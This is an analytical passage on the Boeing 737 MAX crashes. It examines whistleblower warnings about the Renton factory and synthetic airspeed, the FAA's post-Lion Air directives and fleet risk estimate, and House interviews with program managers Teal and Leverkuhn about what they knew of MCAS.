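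On 7 February he sent both lawyers a long email about fatigue, staffing, wiring and failed tests. He wrote that he was not accusing anyone of deliberately endangering the Lion Air aircraft, but that "production mistakes may have been made" on it and perhaps on others. Fennelly replied on 14 February that Boeing had considered his information and that none of its data suggested "embedded quality or safety issues".

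That reply was Boeing's clearest denial, and it relied on data the company already had. Pierson had also asked for interviews. If tired employees had missed defects or left paperwork incomplete, as he feared, those defects and gaps might not be in the database.

On 19 February, Pierson sent a four-page letter to every member of the board. He asked the directors to look into his concerns and pass them on to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the FAA and the Indonesian authorities. He received no reply. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed 19 days after he sent the letter. On 12 March he told the board that he would contact the US agencies himself. The directors he wrote to included David Calhoun, whom Boeing chose that December to replace Muilenburg. Shareholders later sued over the board's oversight of safety.

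Muilenburg gave a different account of Boeing's response at the House hearing in October 2019, saying that the company had examined each work area, added quality checkpoints and reviewed Pierson's concerns. He also said that Boeing had told Pierson which issues it thought it had already dealt with, which Pierson denies. Muilenburg may have been thinking of Fennelly's email, but Fennelly told Pierson that the data showed no problem, not which problems Boeing had fixed. Muilenburg acknowledged that Boeing had not changed the production rate.

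Pierson made slow progress outside the company too. An NTSB investigator interviewed him by telephone on 26 June 2019, but only about the Ethiopian crash. In August the NTSB told him that his concerns fell "outside the scope" of its role in the investigations. The FAA treated his letter of September 2019 as a report to its safety hotline, and did not interview him until after members of Congress had pressed it at a hearing in December. That interview lasted three hours, and by March 2020 the FAA had also interviewed more than a dozen employees at Renton.

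### Whether factory defects contributed to the crashes

Pierson argued that the failures began before MCAS activated, when angle-of-attack sensors gave it false readings. Investigators had not explained why sensors went wrong on two nearly new aircraft from the same factory. He knew that badly installed wires could cause intermittent errors in the data sent to critical systems. He also found 13 other safety incidents on MAX aircraft in their first weeks or months of service. Including the two that crashed, 15 aircraft were affected, about 4 percent of those delivered.

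The 4 percent figure is weak evidence. Pierson acknowledged that he could not compare it with other aircraft, so it does not show that the MAX had an unusual number of incidents. He also told Congress that AOA sensors had a long history of reliability, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of reports of damaged or faulty sensors on US aircraft.

His argument is especially hard to apply to Lion Air flight 610, because the sensor that gave MCAS false readings on that flight was a refurbished replacement installed after the aircraft left Renton. Indonesian investigators found that it was miscalibrated. Its steady error fits a calibration mistake better than a damaged wire, which would more likely produce an intermittent signal.

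But the mechanics needed a replacement sensor because the aircraft already had a fault. In October 2021, Pierson sent the Senate Commerce Committee a chronology of the aircraft's faults. It shows that intermittent problems began on 9 October 2018, 55 days after delivery, when an onboard computer reported an angle of attack out of range. Boeing tested the original sensor in December 2018 and confirmed that it was faulty. A defect from the factory or a supplier may therefore have started the sequence that led to the bad replacement. Such a defect would be an indirect cause at most, because a properly calibrated replacement would have solved the problem. The chronology also doesn't link the original fault to overworked employees at Renton.

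Investigators disagree about flight 302. Ethiopian investigators concluded in their final report, released in December 2022, that the sensor probably failed because of "production quality defects", according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. If they are right, Pierson's suspicion was justified for one of the two crashes.

The US investigators rejected that finding. The NTSB (2022) concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had hit the vane and broken it off. It published its comments on its own website because the Ethiopian bureau had left them out of the final report. The NTSB later said that it had given the Ethiopian investigators evidence of the impact, and that they had left that out too.

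Both sides had a national interest in the answer, because Ethiopia's flag carrier had been flying the aircraft and the NTSB represented the country that built it. The French investigation agency also attributed the failure to a bird strike, and it had no obvious reason to protect Boeing, since France is home to Airbus. The bird strike is the better-supported explanation, though the Ethiopian finding remains in the official report.

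The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the production issues Pierson identified had contributed to either crash, although it reached that conclusion two years before the Ethiopian report. The dispute affects how much blame the factory deserves, but not whether the design was safe, because MCAS would have acted on a false high reading whether a bird, a repair shop or a factory had caused it.

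### How synthetic airspeed works

Ewbank's group had proposed a way to catch false airspeed readings. Pilots need to know their airspeed, the aircraft's speed through the air, because the aircraft can stall if it flies too slowly and suffer structural damage if it flies too fast. Pitot tubes on the nose measure the pressure of the oncoming air, and other openings measure the still-air pressure. The aircraft's computers calculate airspeed from the difference. A bird can damage these probes, and dirt or ice can block them.

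Synthetic airspeed is a second estimate of airspeed that does not use the pitot tubes. Gates, Miletich and Kamb (2019), in *Boeing whistleblower*, report that Boeing's version uses a proprietary formula whose inputs include the angle of attack, the aircraft's weight and the position of its control surfaces. Boeing already had such a system on the 787 Dreamliner.

The basic principle is simple. In steady, level flight, the wings' lift equals the aircraft's weight, which gives an equation for speed:

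V = √(2W / (ρ × S × C))

V is the airspeed, W the weight, ρ the air density and S the wing area. C is the lift coefficient, which measures how effectively the wings produce lift. It rises with the angle of attack until the aircraft is close to a stall. The computer can estimate the speed from the weight, the air density and the angle of attack.

The same calculation can expose a bad angle-of-attack sensor. Suppose an aircraft is flying at 200 knots and a vane reads so high that the computer uses four times the true lift coefficient, C. Because the calculation divides by the square root of C, the computed speed is half the real one, or 100 knots, while the pitot tubes still show about 200. The mismatch shows that some of the data are wrong, and comparing the left and right sides can help identify the faulty sensor. The automatic systems can then stop using the suspect data.

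Ewbank wrote in his complaint that the 787's system was designed to detect false angle-of-attack data and keep other systems from using it. He also wrote that nobody could say for certain that a version on the MAX would have prevented the crashes. Rick Ludtke, a former Boeing engineer who had worked on the proposal with him, thought there was "a very good chance" that it would have.

Ewbank's caution is sensible, because synthetic airspeed would have stopped MCAS only if Boeing had also designed MCAS to ignore data that the check rejected. Boeing could have protected MCAS more simply by having it compare the two sensors already on the aircraft. When Ewbank's group proposed synthetic airspeed as a general improvement to the 737's air data, MCAS still had its weaker, original design, and nobody had identified it as a danger.

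### The 2013 emails and the 2019 complaint

On 26 February 2013, a Boeing employee emailed a 737 technical pilot about synthetic airspeed for the MAX, writing that it would be "a challenge" to put the system on the 737 and that it would have to differ from the 787's. The pilot replied that the system would drastically change the emergency checklist for unreliable airspeed, part of which pilots must memorize. If Boeing made the system standard equipment, the pilot wrote, "it would likely jeopardize the Program directive to maintain Level B training".

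On 3 March 2014, Boeing engineers recommended adding synthetic airspeed to the 737 NG and the MAX at the next suitable software update. They made the case in an internal memo on preventing loss-of-control accidents, which a Boeing vice president signed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, such accidents and events on Boeing aircraft had killed 1,493 people on board and 80 others between 2002 and 2011.

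The memo warned that false air data could set off alerts that pilots could not correct or cancel, including the stick shaker. It added that the 737 was the only Boeing model with no way to replace false air data on a display with correct data. A continuous stick shaker was one of the distractions that Lion Air crews faced in October 2018, so the memo anticipated part of that emergency, although it was not written with MCAS in mind.

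Ewbank left Boeing in April 2015, dissatisfied with his time on the MAX program, and returned in November 2018 to work on the 777X. In his April 2019 complaint, he wrote that managers had twice rejected synthetic airspeed because of "cost and potential (pilot) training impact". The engineers raised it a third time, with chief project engineer Teal, who rejected it for the same reasons.

The 2013 emails strongly support the complaint's claim about training. The technical pilot raised that objection six years before the complaint and before either crash, so the crashes could not have influenced it. The emails do not mention cost. The evidence for that reason comes mainly from Ewbank and Ludtke, and Ludtke told Gates and colleagues that Boeing had "probably" rejected the system because of cost. The two reasons overlap, because extra training would have cost Boeing and its customers money.

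The emails also suggest a third reason, which was doubt that the system was ready. Carlo Ruelos, a retired engineer who had championed it, believed that it was "ready to go" because the MAX had a more powerful air-data computer than the NG. Ray Craig, the MAX's former chief pilot, respected Ewbank but remembered the system as less ready than some colleagues thought, and he defended the program's record on safety. The employee who wrote of "a challenge" in 2013 also expected technical difficulties.

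Leverkuhn, the MAX's general manager, told the House committee that he had not heard of the proposal until news reports appeared in 2019. He said managers sometimes rejected changes because of schedule or cost, or because the aircraft did not require the function. Ludtke described a similar rule that the program added only what the aircraft needed to work or to win certification. He considered this a break with Boeing's earlier practice of using new programs to introduce safety improvements.

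Ewbank's complaint covered more than synthetic airspeed. He accused managers of caring more about cost and schedule than about safety and quality. He also described how European regulators asked Boeing about 737 autothrottles that had disconnected during landing approaches. The regulators knew of five cases, and Ewbank found five more in Boeing's records. He wrote that his manager decided not to tell the regulators about the additional cases. Four days before the complaint, Muilenburg had denied that any technical slip by Boeing led to the crashes, which Ewbank called "a false statement".

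In a June 2020 letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, Ewbank wrote that in 2015 his manager had argued against synthetic airspeed by saying, "People have to die before Boeing will change things." This is one man's recollection five years later. The Herald's *Boeing whistleblower alleges systemic problems with 737 Max* reports that Ewbank had also given details of his allegations to the House investigators, so his letter, his complaint and parts of the House committee's account are not independent of one another.

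### What each recipient had to do

To approve the 2014 proposal, managers would have had to accept extra cost, a harder certification and a risk to Level B training for a benefit that no regulation required. The engineers could cite past accidents, but no failure of the MAX itself. Rejecting the proposal was a poor decision in hindsight, but managers on any aircraft program have to turn down some worthwhile improvements.

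Campbell's position was different in June 2018, because Pierson was reporting a problem that already existed. Acting on the main recommendation would have delayed deliveries during a production increase that Boeing had announced publicly. Campbell would also have had to accept that his own factory might be producing unsafe aircraft. But Pierson suggested a less disruptive option in July, which was to analyze whether the conditions had created hidden risks. Boeing could have done that without stopping the line, and it would have been the best way to find out whether Pierson was right.

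Pierson's requests to Muilenburg and the directors were even easier to meet. He asked the chief executive for a contact in the accident investigation, and asked the board to forward his information to the authorities. Boeing could have done both without agreeing with him or slowing production. By then, however, the company faced possible liability for 189 deaths, and lawyers were handling his concerns. They took the issue to be whether Boeing's data showed a defect, which Pierson thought the accident investigators should decide.

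The ethics office could investigate how managers had decided to reject the feature years before, and whether they were still treating safety proposals the same way, but it could not restore the feature. Boeing declined to say what it did about the complaint, citing confidentiality. CNN's *Boeing engineer filed complaint alleging culture of profit over safety* (2019) reports that the company gave the complaint to the Justice Department, which was already investigating the MAX. The FBI interviewed at least two Boeing employees about the complaint.

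Ewbank also took a personal risk that Pierson no longer faced when he wrote to Muilenburg after retiring. In the complaint, Ewbank wrote that his fear of retaliation was "high" and that colleagues had kept quiet about similar concerns because they feared for their jobs. A 2016 Boeing survey had already found that many ARs felt undue pressure. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021) lists Ewbank and Pierson among the people whose information helped shape a December 2020 aviation safety law. The law gave employees of aircraft manufacturers federal whistleblower protections similar to those airline employees already had.

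## Records from the months between the two crashes

While Pierson was writing to Boeing's leaders about the factory, Boeing and the FAA were working out how MCAS had contributed to the Lion Air crash. Within ten days of the crash, both had warned pilots that one false sensor reading could cause the plane to push its nose down repeatedly. They kept the MAX flying because they expected crews to cope until Boeing changed the software.

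### Three notices in five days

On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin for the pilots' manual, warning that false angle-of-attack data could make the stabilizer move nose-down for up to 10 seconds at a time. Pilots could stop and reverse the movement with the trim switches, but it might start again five seconds after they released them. The cycle would continue until they used the cutout switches. Boeing told crews to follow the existing procedure for a runaway stabilizer. The bulletin did not mention MCAS, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure points out.

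The description was accurate. It also connected a bad sensor to repeated activation, a connection that does not appear in the surviving minutes of the June 2016 review meeting.

Boeing listed nine signs that pilots might notice, including the stick shaker, heavier controls and disagreeing airspeed readings. The committee objected that Boeing did not warn how confusing several alerts at once could be. It cited a 2016 dissertation which found that startled pilots need 30 to 60 seconds to recover their full mental abilities. MCAS could activate at least twice in that time.

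The list included the AOA Disagree alert, which Boeing said would appear only "if the AOA indicator option is installed". Boeing was now telling pilots that the alert did not work without the option, but the wording made a known fault look like a normal feature of the aircraft.

The FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to operators, on 7 November. It warned of "possible impact with terrain" and gave almost the same list of signs, but mentioned neither MCAS nor the Lion Air crash. FAA staff had named MCAS in a draft. The New York Times later reported that a manager told the agency's engineers to remove the name at the last minute. Dickson, who became FAA administrator after both crashes, confirmed that the agency had removed it.

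Dickson explained that MCAS's role in the crash was still unclear, and that a name missing from pilots' documents could confuse them in an emergency. The FAA wanted crews to recognize a runaway stabilizer, not troubleshoot MCAS. That is a reasonable priority for a checklist used in the air, but pilots could have read an explanation of MCAS on the ground. And the name was unfamiliar partly because the FAA had agreed to leave it out of the manual.

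Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the directive was "clearly insufficient". She believed that pilots could not properly understand the failure without knowing how MCAS used the sensors, and that the FAA should have required training on it.

Boeing identified MCAS by name in a message to all its 737 customers on 10 November. The company explained what triggered the system, how far and how fast it moved the stabilizer, and that it could activate repeatedly. Boeing wrote that many airlines had asked for this information.

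On 27 November, Boeing officials met leaders of the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. One Boeing official denied that a single failure could defeat MCAS, because Boeing counted the "trained pilot" as part of the system. A union official answered that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane". The Boeing officials expected to finish a software fix in about six weeks. They did not mention the 2012 simulator trial in which a test pilot had reacted too slowly, and the committee could not tell whether they knew about it.

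### Boeing's safety board

On 15 November, Boeing's Safety Review Board classified false angle-of-attack data on the MAX as a safety issue affecting the whole aircraft. The U.S. House of Representatives (2020) printed the board's slides with the record of a December 2019 hearing.

The board judged that a crew's "inappropriate" response to a faulty sensor could prevent a safe flight and landing, and that this was likely to happen more than once in a billion flights, the threshold Boeing's guidelines used for catastrophic events. The decision replaced a 6 November decision that had put the problem in a miscellaneous category.

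The slides also warned that repeated MCAS cycles "can exceed column authority" if the pilot does not fully trim back after each one, meaning that pulling on the control column might no longer be enough to raise the nose. In June 2016, a Boeing engineer had described this danger as a "large mistrim" and had not considered it a safety matter.

### The FAA's estimate of future crashes

On 3 December, FAA staff prepared a risk assessment using the agency's Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology, which estimates how often a fault will occur across a fleet, how often it will lead to an accident, and how many people each accident will kill.

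The FAA estimated that the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019). The FAA assumed a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. Marco News gives the fleet's lifetime as about 45 years, while the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives 30. The FAA estimated about 2,900 deaths, or roughly 190 per accident, assuming that everyone on board would die, along with five people on the ground for every 100 on the aircraft.

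The estimate depended heavily on how pilots would respond. According to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), DeFazio said at the hearing that the FAA assumed 99 crews in 100 would follow its directive and react correctly within 10 seconds. The figure of 15 accidents therefore already accounted for the directive's expected benefit.

If only one crew in 100 fails to recover from a false activation, 15.4 accidents imply about 1,540 false activations, or about one a week worldwide over 30 years.

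The danger before the fix was much smaller, because few of the 4,800 aircraft existed yet and the FAA expected the new software by July 2019. Suppose that all 4,800 would fly for 30 years, and that airlines would fly the MAX for about 250 aircraft-years between the analysis and July. The same rate then gives two or three false activations in that period. The chance of a crash depends on the crews:

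| Share of crews that fail | Accidents over the fleet's life | Rough chance of a crash before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 3% |
| 1 in 10 | 150 | 23% |
| 1 in 2 | 770 | 74% |

These calculations are rough, but they show why the FAA could predict 15 crashes and still consider a few more months of flying acceptable, and how much depended on the assumption about pilots.

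The FAA had no good evidence for assuming that the failure rate would fall as low as one in 100. By December, two Lion Air crews had faced a false activation and one had crashed, while one of the two pilots in Boeing's 2012 trial had missed the 10-second limit. Both samples are too small to establish a failure rate. The FAA did have reason to expect better results after the notices, because the Lion Air crews had known nothing about MCAS.

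An FAA spokesman defended the method, saying such analyses tend to overstate risk because they take the most conservative approach, according to ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing’s 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights*. The assumption that 99 percent of crews would succeed was not conservative, though other inputs may have been. DeFazio said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer fatal accidents.

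### Who saw the estimate and why the MAX kept flying

A review board at the FAA's Seattle certification office considered the analysis on 11 December. The form for that meeting described repeated MCAS commands from one bad sensor as a possible cause of a crash. It also recorded that "fleet risk is sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the new software.

It is not clear who else saw the analysis. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure asked the FAA who had known about it and requested internal messages, but the agency replied only that committee staff had interviewed the people who prepared it. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, said he was not familiar with the details, though he believed his staff had used the process correctly.

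Bahrami also said that the later discoveries about MCAS, including its reliance on one sensor, raised no serious concerns for him because the cockpit design relied on pilots to intervene. On 14 February 2019, he briefed DeFazio and Larsen, and the FAA described the Lion Air crash to them as a "one-off". That was hard to reconcile with an analysis that had predicted more crashes unless Boeing changed the software.

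At the December 2019 hearing, Dickson defended the decision not to ground the MAX by saying the FAA had not known the root cause of the crash. In later written answers, he acknowledged that the agency had known a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, and that it had already decided on a design change when it issued the directive. A better defense is that the FAA believed the directive was enough for the time being, as Aerospace America reported.

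The number of aircraft at risk grew as Boeing delivered nearly 150 more between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft or required simulator training on the failure while it waited for the fix. Either would have been expensive for airlines, but training would at least have tested the assumption about how crews would respond.

### Boeing's presentation of 17 December

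At a meeting on 17 December, Boeing told the FAA how it had developed and certified MCAS. The House Transportation Committee published an updated set of slides that Boeing sent the agency after the meeting, so they may differ from the ones officials saw there.

Boeing concluded that all its certification documents complied with the rules. It listed the weaknesses it found under two headings, "Opportunities to Enhance Records of Decisions" and "Inconsistencies". The first heading included the 2016 judgment that repeated MCAS activation was no worse than a single activation, which Boeing had recorded only in an email. It also included the removal of MCAS from the pilots' manual, because Boeing and the FAA had not recorded their reasons in formal minutes.

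Boeing listed several mismatches between its documents and the finished aircraft:

- The safety analysis for the stabilizer still described the preliminary limits on MCAS.
- Boeing had finished its study of single and multiple failures before the redesign and had not repeated it.
- Training material for mechanics described MCAS as it was before flight tests.
- The list of abbreviations in the pilots' manual still included MCAS, left over from an earlier draft.

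Boeing found "no process violation or non-compliance" in any of these. It argued that repeating the failure study would have led to the same conclusion, because the study already assumed the crew would respond. The Lion Air crash had called that assumption into question.

According to the slides, Boeing did not evaluate MCAS separately as a novel feature in the failure study because a tanker version of the 767 already had the system. But in November 2016 Boeing had described MCAS to European regulators as a "New system on the 737 MAX", and the version on its KC-46 tanker had safeguards that the MAX lacked.

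The presentation is also hard to reconcile with the safety board's decision a month earlier. In December, Boeing reported the old judgment on repeated activation without saying that the board had since identified a way for repeated cycles to overpower the column. Boeing may have meant only to explain what its engineers had decided in 2016. Still, it presented a mistaken safety judgment as a gap in its records, though it did not conceal the hazard itself, since the FAA already knew that repeated activation was dangerous.

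### The letter of 30 January

On 13 December 2018, the head of the FAA board that set MAX training requirements asked Boeing to propose training for the revised MCAS. Boeing replied on 30 January 2019 that Level A training, which is reading only, would be enough. It wrote that the MCAS differences "do not affect pilot knowledge, skills, abilities, or flight safety". It also said its original reason for leaving MCAS out of the manual "remains valid".

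Boeing could argue that the new software would be safer and so require less training. Its defense of originally leaving out MCAS was much weaker, because it had reasoned that pilots would not notice the system working, but since November it had been telling them how to stop it.

In a reply on 1 March, the FAA official agreed to evaluate the proposal in simulators in Miami on 13 March but warned that the change might not qualify for Level A. At that level, a pilot who forgets the material must still be able to fly safely. The official also reminded Boeing that it had originally presented MCAS as operating "way" outside the normal envelope, the wording Forkner had used in his emails. Forkner's chat about MCAS activating at low speed did not become public until that October.

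Flight 302 crashed nine days after the FAA's reply. The FAA grounded the MAX on the day planned for the simulator tests.

### The FAA's unfinished review

In January 2019, the FAA office that supervised Boeing began its own review of how the company had certified MCAS. According to the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, this was the agency's first detailed analysis of the system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure later examined a draft of the review dated 8 February.

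The reviewers found no noncompliance, but they found that some of the evidence was missing from the documents specified in the certification plans. Boeing supported parts of its case with emails and internal coordination sheets, not all of which the FAA could have found by following the plans. The reviewers also noted that the FAA had accepted some of Boeing's assumptions. They suggested improvements but required no corrective action.

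Given the mention of coordination sheets, FAA staff may have seen the ten-second simulator result before the second crash. However, Boeing's lawyers later found no record of sharing the sheets that contained it, and the published extracts do not identify which sheets the reviewers saw.

The draft was still going through management review when flight 302 crashed on 10 March, and the FAA never finished it. The next day, an employee opened and printed the file, and the FAA told foreign regulators that the MAX could keep flying because the agency did not yet have data to justify any action.

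## Testimony on who had seen the warnings and why they went no further

Between 2012 and early 2019, Boeing employees wrote down at least eleven warnings, pointed questions or troubling findings about the MAX. The table shows who is known to have received each one and what happened as a result.

| Date | Subject and channel | Known recipients | Answer | Did Boeing tell the FAA? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
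| Nov. 2012 onward | Test pilot's ten-second reaction; email, then coordination sheets | Two test pilots, at least four ARs | Failure rated hazardous, not catastrophic | Boeing found no record of it |
| 2013–2014 | Synthetic airspeed; emails and a memo | A technical pilot, a vice president, Teal | Managers rejected it | Not known |
| July 2014 | Doubt about pilots' trim skills; message | Forkner | "Probably true," but Level B came first | Not known |
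| 17 Dec. 2015 | Reliance on one sensor; email | Unnamed colleagues | No published reply | No sign of it |
| 13 June 2016 | MCAS undoing a pilot's trim; squawk | Engineers and test pilots | Higher activation threshold | Not known |
| 15 June 2016 | Faulty sensor data; email | Several engineers | MCAS "shuts down immediately" | No sign of it |
| 20 June 2016 | Possible "large mistrim"; email | Another engineer | Review meeting saw no need to redesign | In December 2018 |
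| Nov. 2016 | MCAS active at low speed in a simulator; chat | A colleague of Forkner's | None known | No, according to prosecutors |
| Aug. 2017 | AOA Disagree alert not working; problem report | Engineers, pilots, an AR, the supplier | Repair put off until 2020 | After the Lion Air crash |
| Feb.–May 2018 | Faulty training simulators; chats and emails | Colleagues | Managers kept to the schedule | Not known |
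| June 2018–Feb. 2019 | Factory conditions; emails, letters, a meeting | Campbell, Muilenburg, two lawyers, the board | No halt; "no safety issues" in the data | No; Pierson did so himself in 2019 |

There is no record that Boeing passed any of these warnings to the FAA before the Lion Air crash. Only the synthetic airspeed proposal and Pierson's complaints are known to have reached senior managers. The messages about how MCAS could fail stayed among engineers, pilots and authorized representatives (ARs), so House investigators asked the two managers who had run the program what they had known.

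### The chief project engineer

Committee staff questioned Michael Teal by video on 11 May 2020. In the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Interview of Michael T. Teal* (2020), he agreed that when he approved MCAS he did not know that it used a single AOA sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that Boeing had found that a pilot reaction slower than ten seconds could be catastrophic. He learned about the sensor after the first crash, "most likely through the press," and about the ten-second figure while preparing with lawyers for the interview. He added that he had always known a runaway stabilizer could be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene.

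Teal, a structural engineer by training, said his team had told him only that the aircraft needed a function called MCAS to pass certification. He left the details to the stability and control engineers, the flight-controls engineers and the pilots. If they agreed that a design was safe and complied with the rules, he did not expect them to bring him their reasoning.

Teal did look into a technical problem when it threatened certification. In 2016 a test pilot reported that the control column felt wrong as the aircraft approached a stall, and that the FAA would not accept it. Teal asked other pilots to fly the same conditions, and they reached the same conclusion. He also recalled asking whether Boeing could get an exemption. Nobody had told him that the single sensor was an obstacle to certification, so he had no similar reason to question it.

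Teal defended MCAS's repeated activation and its reliance on one sensor. He said a disoriented pilot in cloud might approach a stall a second time, and MCAS would then need to act again. That reasoning does not apply when one sensor has been stuck on the same reading throughout. He also pointed out that Speed Trim on the older 737 had always relied on one sensor and that the 737's safety record was good. But pilots of the older 737 could also stop the stabilizer by moving the control column, which did not stop MCAS.

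He left the MAX program in November 2017 and took no part in the response to either crash. When staff told him that Boeing was removing repeated activation, he said he had not known, although the company had announced it publicly.

### The head of the program

Keith Leverkuhn, the general manager from April 2013 to April 2018, gave a similar account eight days later. He said in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Interview of Keith Leverkuhn* (2020) that before the Lion Air crash he had not heard of any employee's concern about MCAS, and had not known that it could activate repeatedly or that it used one sensor. He did not consider either feature a mistake, given what Boeing then knew and assumed. He thought the error was in the assumptions about how people would interact with the machine. He knew of no Boeing assessment of how fast pilots would react to a false MCAS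 activation with all the accompanying alerts. Shepardson and Rucinski report that he also told investigators, "I don't consider the development of the airplane to be a failure."

The two men disagreed about who had approved the 2016 redesign. Teal told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that the program manager had no responsibility for a change of that kind. He said of his own part, "I suppose I would say I approved it." Leverkuhn said he had given "de facto approval" at a briefing, and that the change would probably not have gone ahead if he had objected. As far as he knew, nobody had signed a form.

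Leverkuhn said the specialists had largely settled on the solution by the time of that briefing. Each manager was thus approving a conclusion that others had reached, and neither described a step that would have required him to ask what happened if the sensor failed. The engineers described the technical change in the coordination sheet, but Teal said he did not recall whether he had been sent the coordination sheets on MCAS. He may therefore have received a document containing the ten-second result without reading that far.

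### What the chief executive had heard

Leverkuhn briefed Dennis Muilenburg about once a quarter. Leverkuhn first told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had never briefed senior executives on MCAS before certification. He then corrected himself, saying that during flight testing in 2016 he had reported a problem with the aircraft's behavior near a stall and had probably said that MCAS was the remedy. Muilenburg may have known of MCAS by name more than two years before the Lion Air crash, but Leverkuhn said he did not brief him on the details of the change.

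Muilenburg testified before both houses of Congress in October 2019. He told senators that he had learned of Forkner's 2016 messages early that year, before the second crash, when lawyers were collecting documents for the Justice Department. He said he had relied on the lawyers to give the messages to the authorities and had learned what was in them only shortly before the hearings.

If Muilenburg's account is accurate, the chief executive knew of the messages while the MAX was still flying, but as evidence in an investigation rather than as safety information. Boeing similarly passed Pierson's letters to its lawyers that winter. Lawyers have good reason to control documents that prosecutors want, but someone with technical knowledge also needed to ask whether the messages showed that the FAA had based pilot training on a false description of MCAS.

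Hamilton, who testified alongside Muilenburg in the House, attributed the December 2015 email to an open culture, and Teal also called the MAX program's culture "very open." The emails partly support this, since the engineers wrote freely and colleagues often replied within days. But an open culture also depends on someone checking the answers, which Hamilton did not address in his defense.

### How far to trust the interviews

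The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure conducted about two dozen official interviews and obtained an estimated 600,000 pages of records, according to its final report. Teal and Leverkuhn were not under oath, but committee staff warned both that lying to Congress is a federal crime.

The Justice Department was investigating the MAX at the time, which gave any witness a reason to be careful. Admitting to having approved a system without understanding it was professionally embarrassing for a manager, but it was also legally useful. Fraud requires an intent to deceive, and a person can hardly have hidden a danger they did not know about. The managers' statements are therefore less clearly against their own interest than they first appear.

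Both men were still Boeing vice presidents, and company lawyers attended the interviews. Leverkuhn named Craig Primis as the lawyer representing him personally, though Primis had introduced himself as appearing for Boeing. Neither witness was speaking independently of the company, though this does not show that anyone shaped their answers.

Preparation can help witnesses remember, but it also makes it harder to tell what they knew at the time. Teal had reviewed documents with lawyers and repeatedly said that he had first learned of something that way. When staff asked him to identify the people in a 2017 chat about Lion Air, Primis objected that the answer might be privileged. Fortune (2020) reports that in December 2019 an FAA lawyer warned that an FAA official was having difficulty recalling documents and events because committee staff had refused to give him questions in advance.

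One of Leverkuhn's answers shows how unreliable an honest memory can be. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure asked him about a 2016 test flight on which an engine had shut down. He did not recall it, which surprised him because he would expect to remember such an event. After a break, he said he remembered it "quite well." A question about how a sensor fed software would have been much easier to forget than an engine shutdown.

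The flat denials deserve more weight than the many answers of "I don't recall." Both men said they had not known about the single sensor. One email to either of them could have disproved this, but no published document does. Teal said only that he did not recall anyone bringing him concerns about MCAS. The interviews are therefore good evidence that two senior managers did not understand the system's main weakness, but weaker evidence that nobody had tried to tell them. Because neither man had taken part in the engineers' discussions, they could not explain what the engineers had been thinking.

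### No duty to disclose

One explanation in the committee's report, as quoted by Courthouse News, is that Boeing "was not required to share" the ten-second result with the FAA or its customers. The committee called the company's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" and argued that disclosure should be required.

Boeing did tell the FAA about problems that stood in the way of certification. Teal told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in an interview that Boeing had reported, before the official test flights, that the MAX did not meet the requirement for handling near a stall. The company had to fix that to get its certificate. It had no such obligation after a slow simulator run once engineers had decided that the failure was only hazardous.

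No regulation stopped an engineer from telling Teal about the result, so the lack of a rule cannot explain why Boeing's own managers did not hear of it. The lack of a rule is also a weak explanation in the case of the AOA Disagree alert, because the approved design required a working alert. When staff asked Teal whether Boeing had an ethical duty to tell customers that the alert did not work, he answered, "I don't know the answer."

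### Divided loyalties and the 2016 survey

Teal told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that ARs wore "two hats," but usually not at the same time. He said they worked as Boeing's technical experts during design and acted officially for the FAA only when they judged whether the finished design complied with the rules, up to a year later. A committee investigator said this sounded like "a huge conflict." Teal thought it an improvement on the older system, in which the people who judged compliance saw a design only at the end.

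If ARs generally saw their job this way, it would help explain why the December 2015 question went no further. Its writer was an AR, but the design was still in development. On Teal's account, the exchange was a Boeing engineer asking colleagues for technical information, and the FAA had no part in it. By the time an AR formally assessed compliance, colleagues had already answered the question.

A November 2016 Boeing survey suggests that pressure was also common. Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure told Leverkuhn that 39 percent of respondents had perceived "potential undue influence." He said he had known of the survey and its results at the time. Earlier in the interview, he had said he believed the ARs' independence was preserved. Teal, whose decisions depended heavily on candid advice from ARs, said he had learned of the survey only while preparing to testify.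 He recalled probably one formal complaint of undue pressure on the MAX, from someone in the engine group.

The survey does not show that pressure kept anyone from speaking up about MCAS. In Teal's interview, staff said the respondents were Boeing employees, including ARs, who "felt they had been subject to undue pressure." That is a stronger claim than saying they had perceived potential influence in some situation. Neither exchange established how many people had answered. Employees who had felt pressure may have been more eager than others to respond, or more afraid to respond.

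ARs also sometimes prevailed over Boeing. The test pilot who reported the stall problem was an AR, and Boeing changed the aircraft. Leverkuhn recalled an AR taking a stricter view than the company on fire protection around the engines. Boeing appealed to the FAA, which sided with the AR. In both cases the AR believed that the design broke a rule. None of the published messages shows an AR concluding that the single sensor broke a rule and then keeping quiet, so it is more likely that ARs never saw the sensor as a compliance issue.

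### Reporting lines

Around 1,500 Boeing engineers worked on the MAX, but none reported to Teal, its chief project engineer. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he told the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. They reported through leaders for systems, structures, engines, interiors and integration, who answered to Leverkuhn or, later, to a director of engineering. Boeing reasoned that a chief engineer with no staff or budget to manage could concentrate on safety and product integrity.

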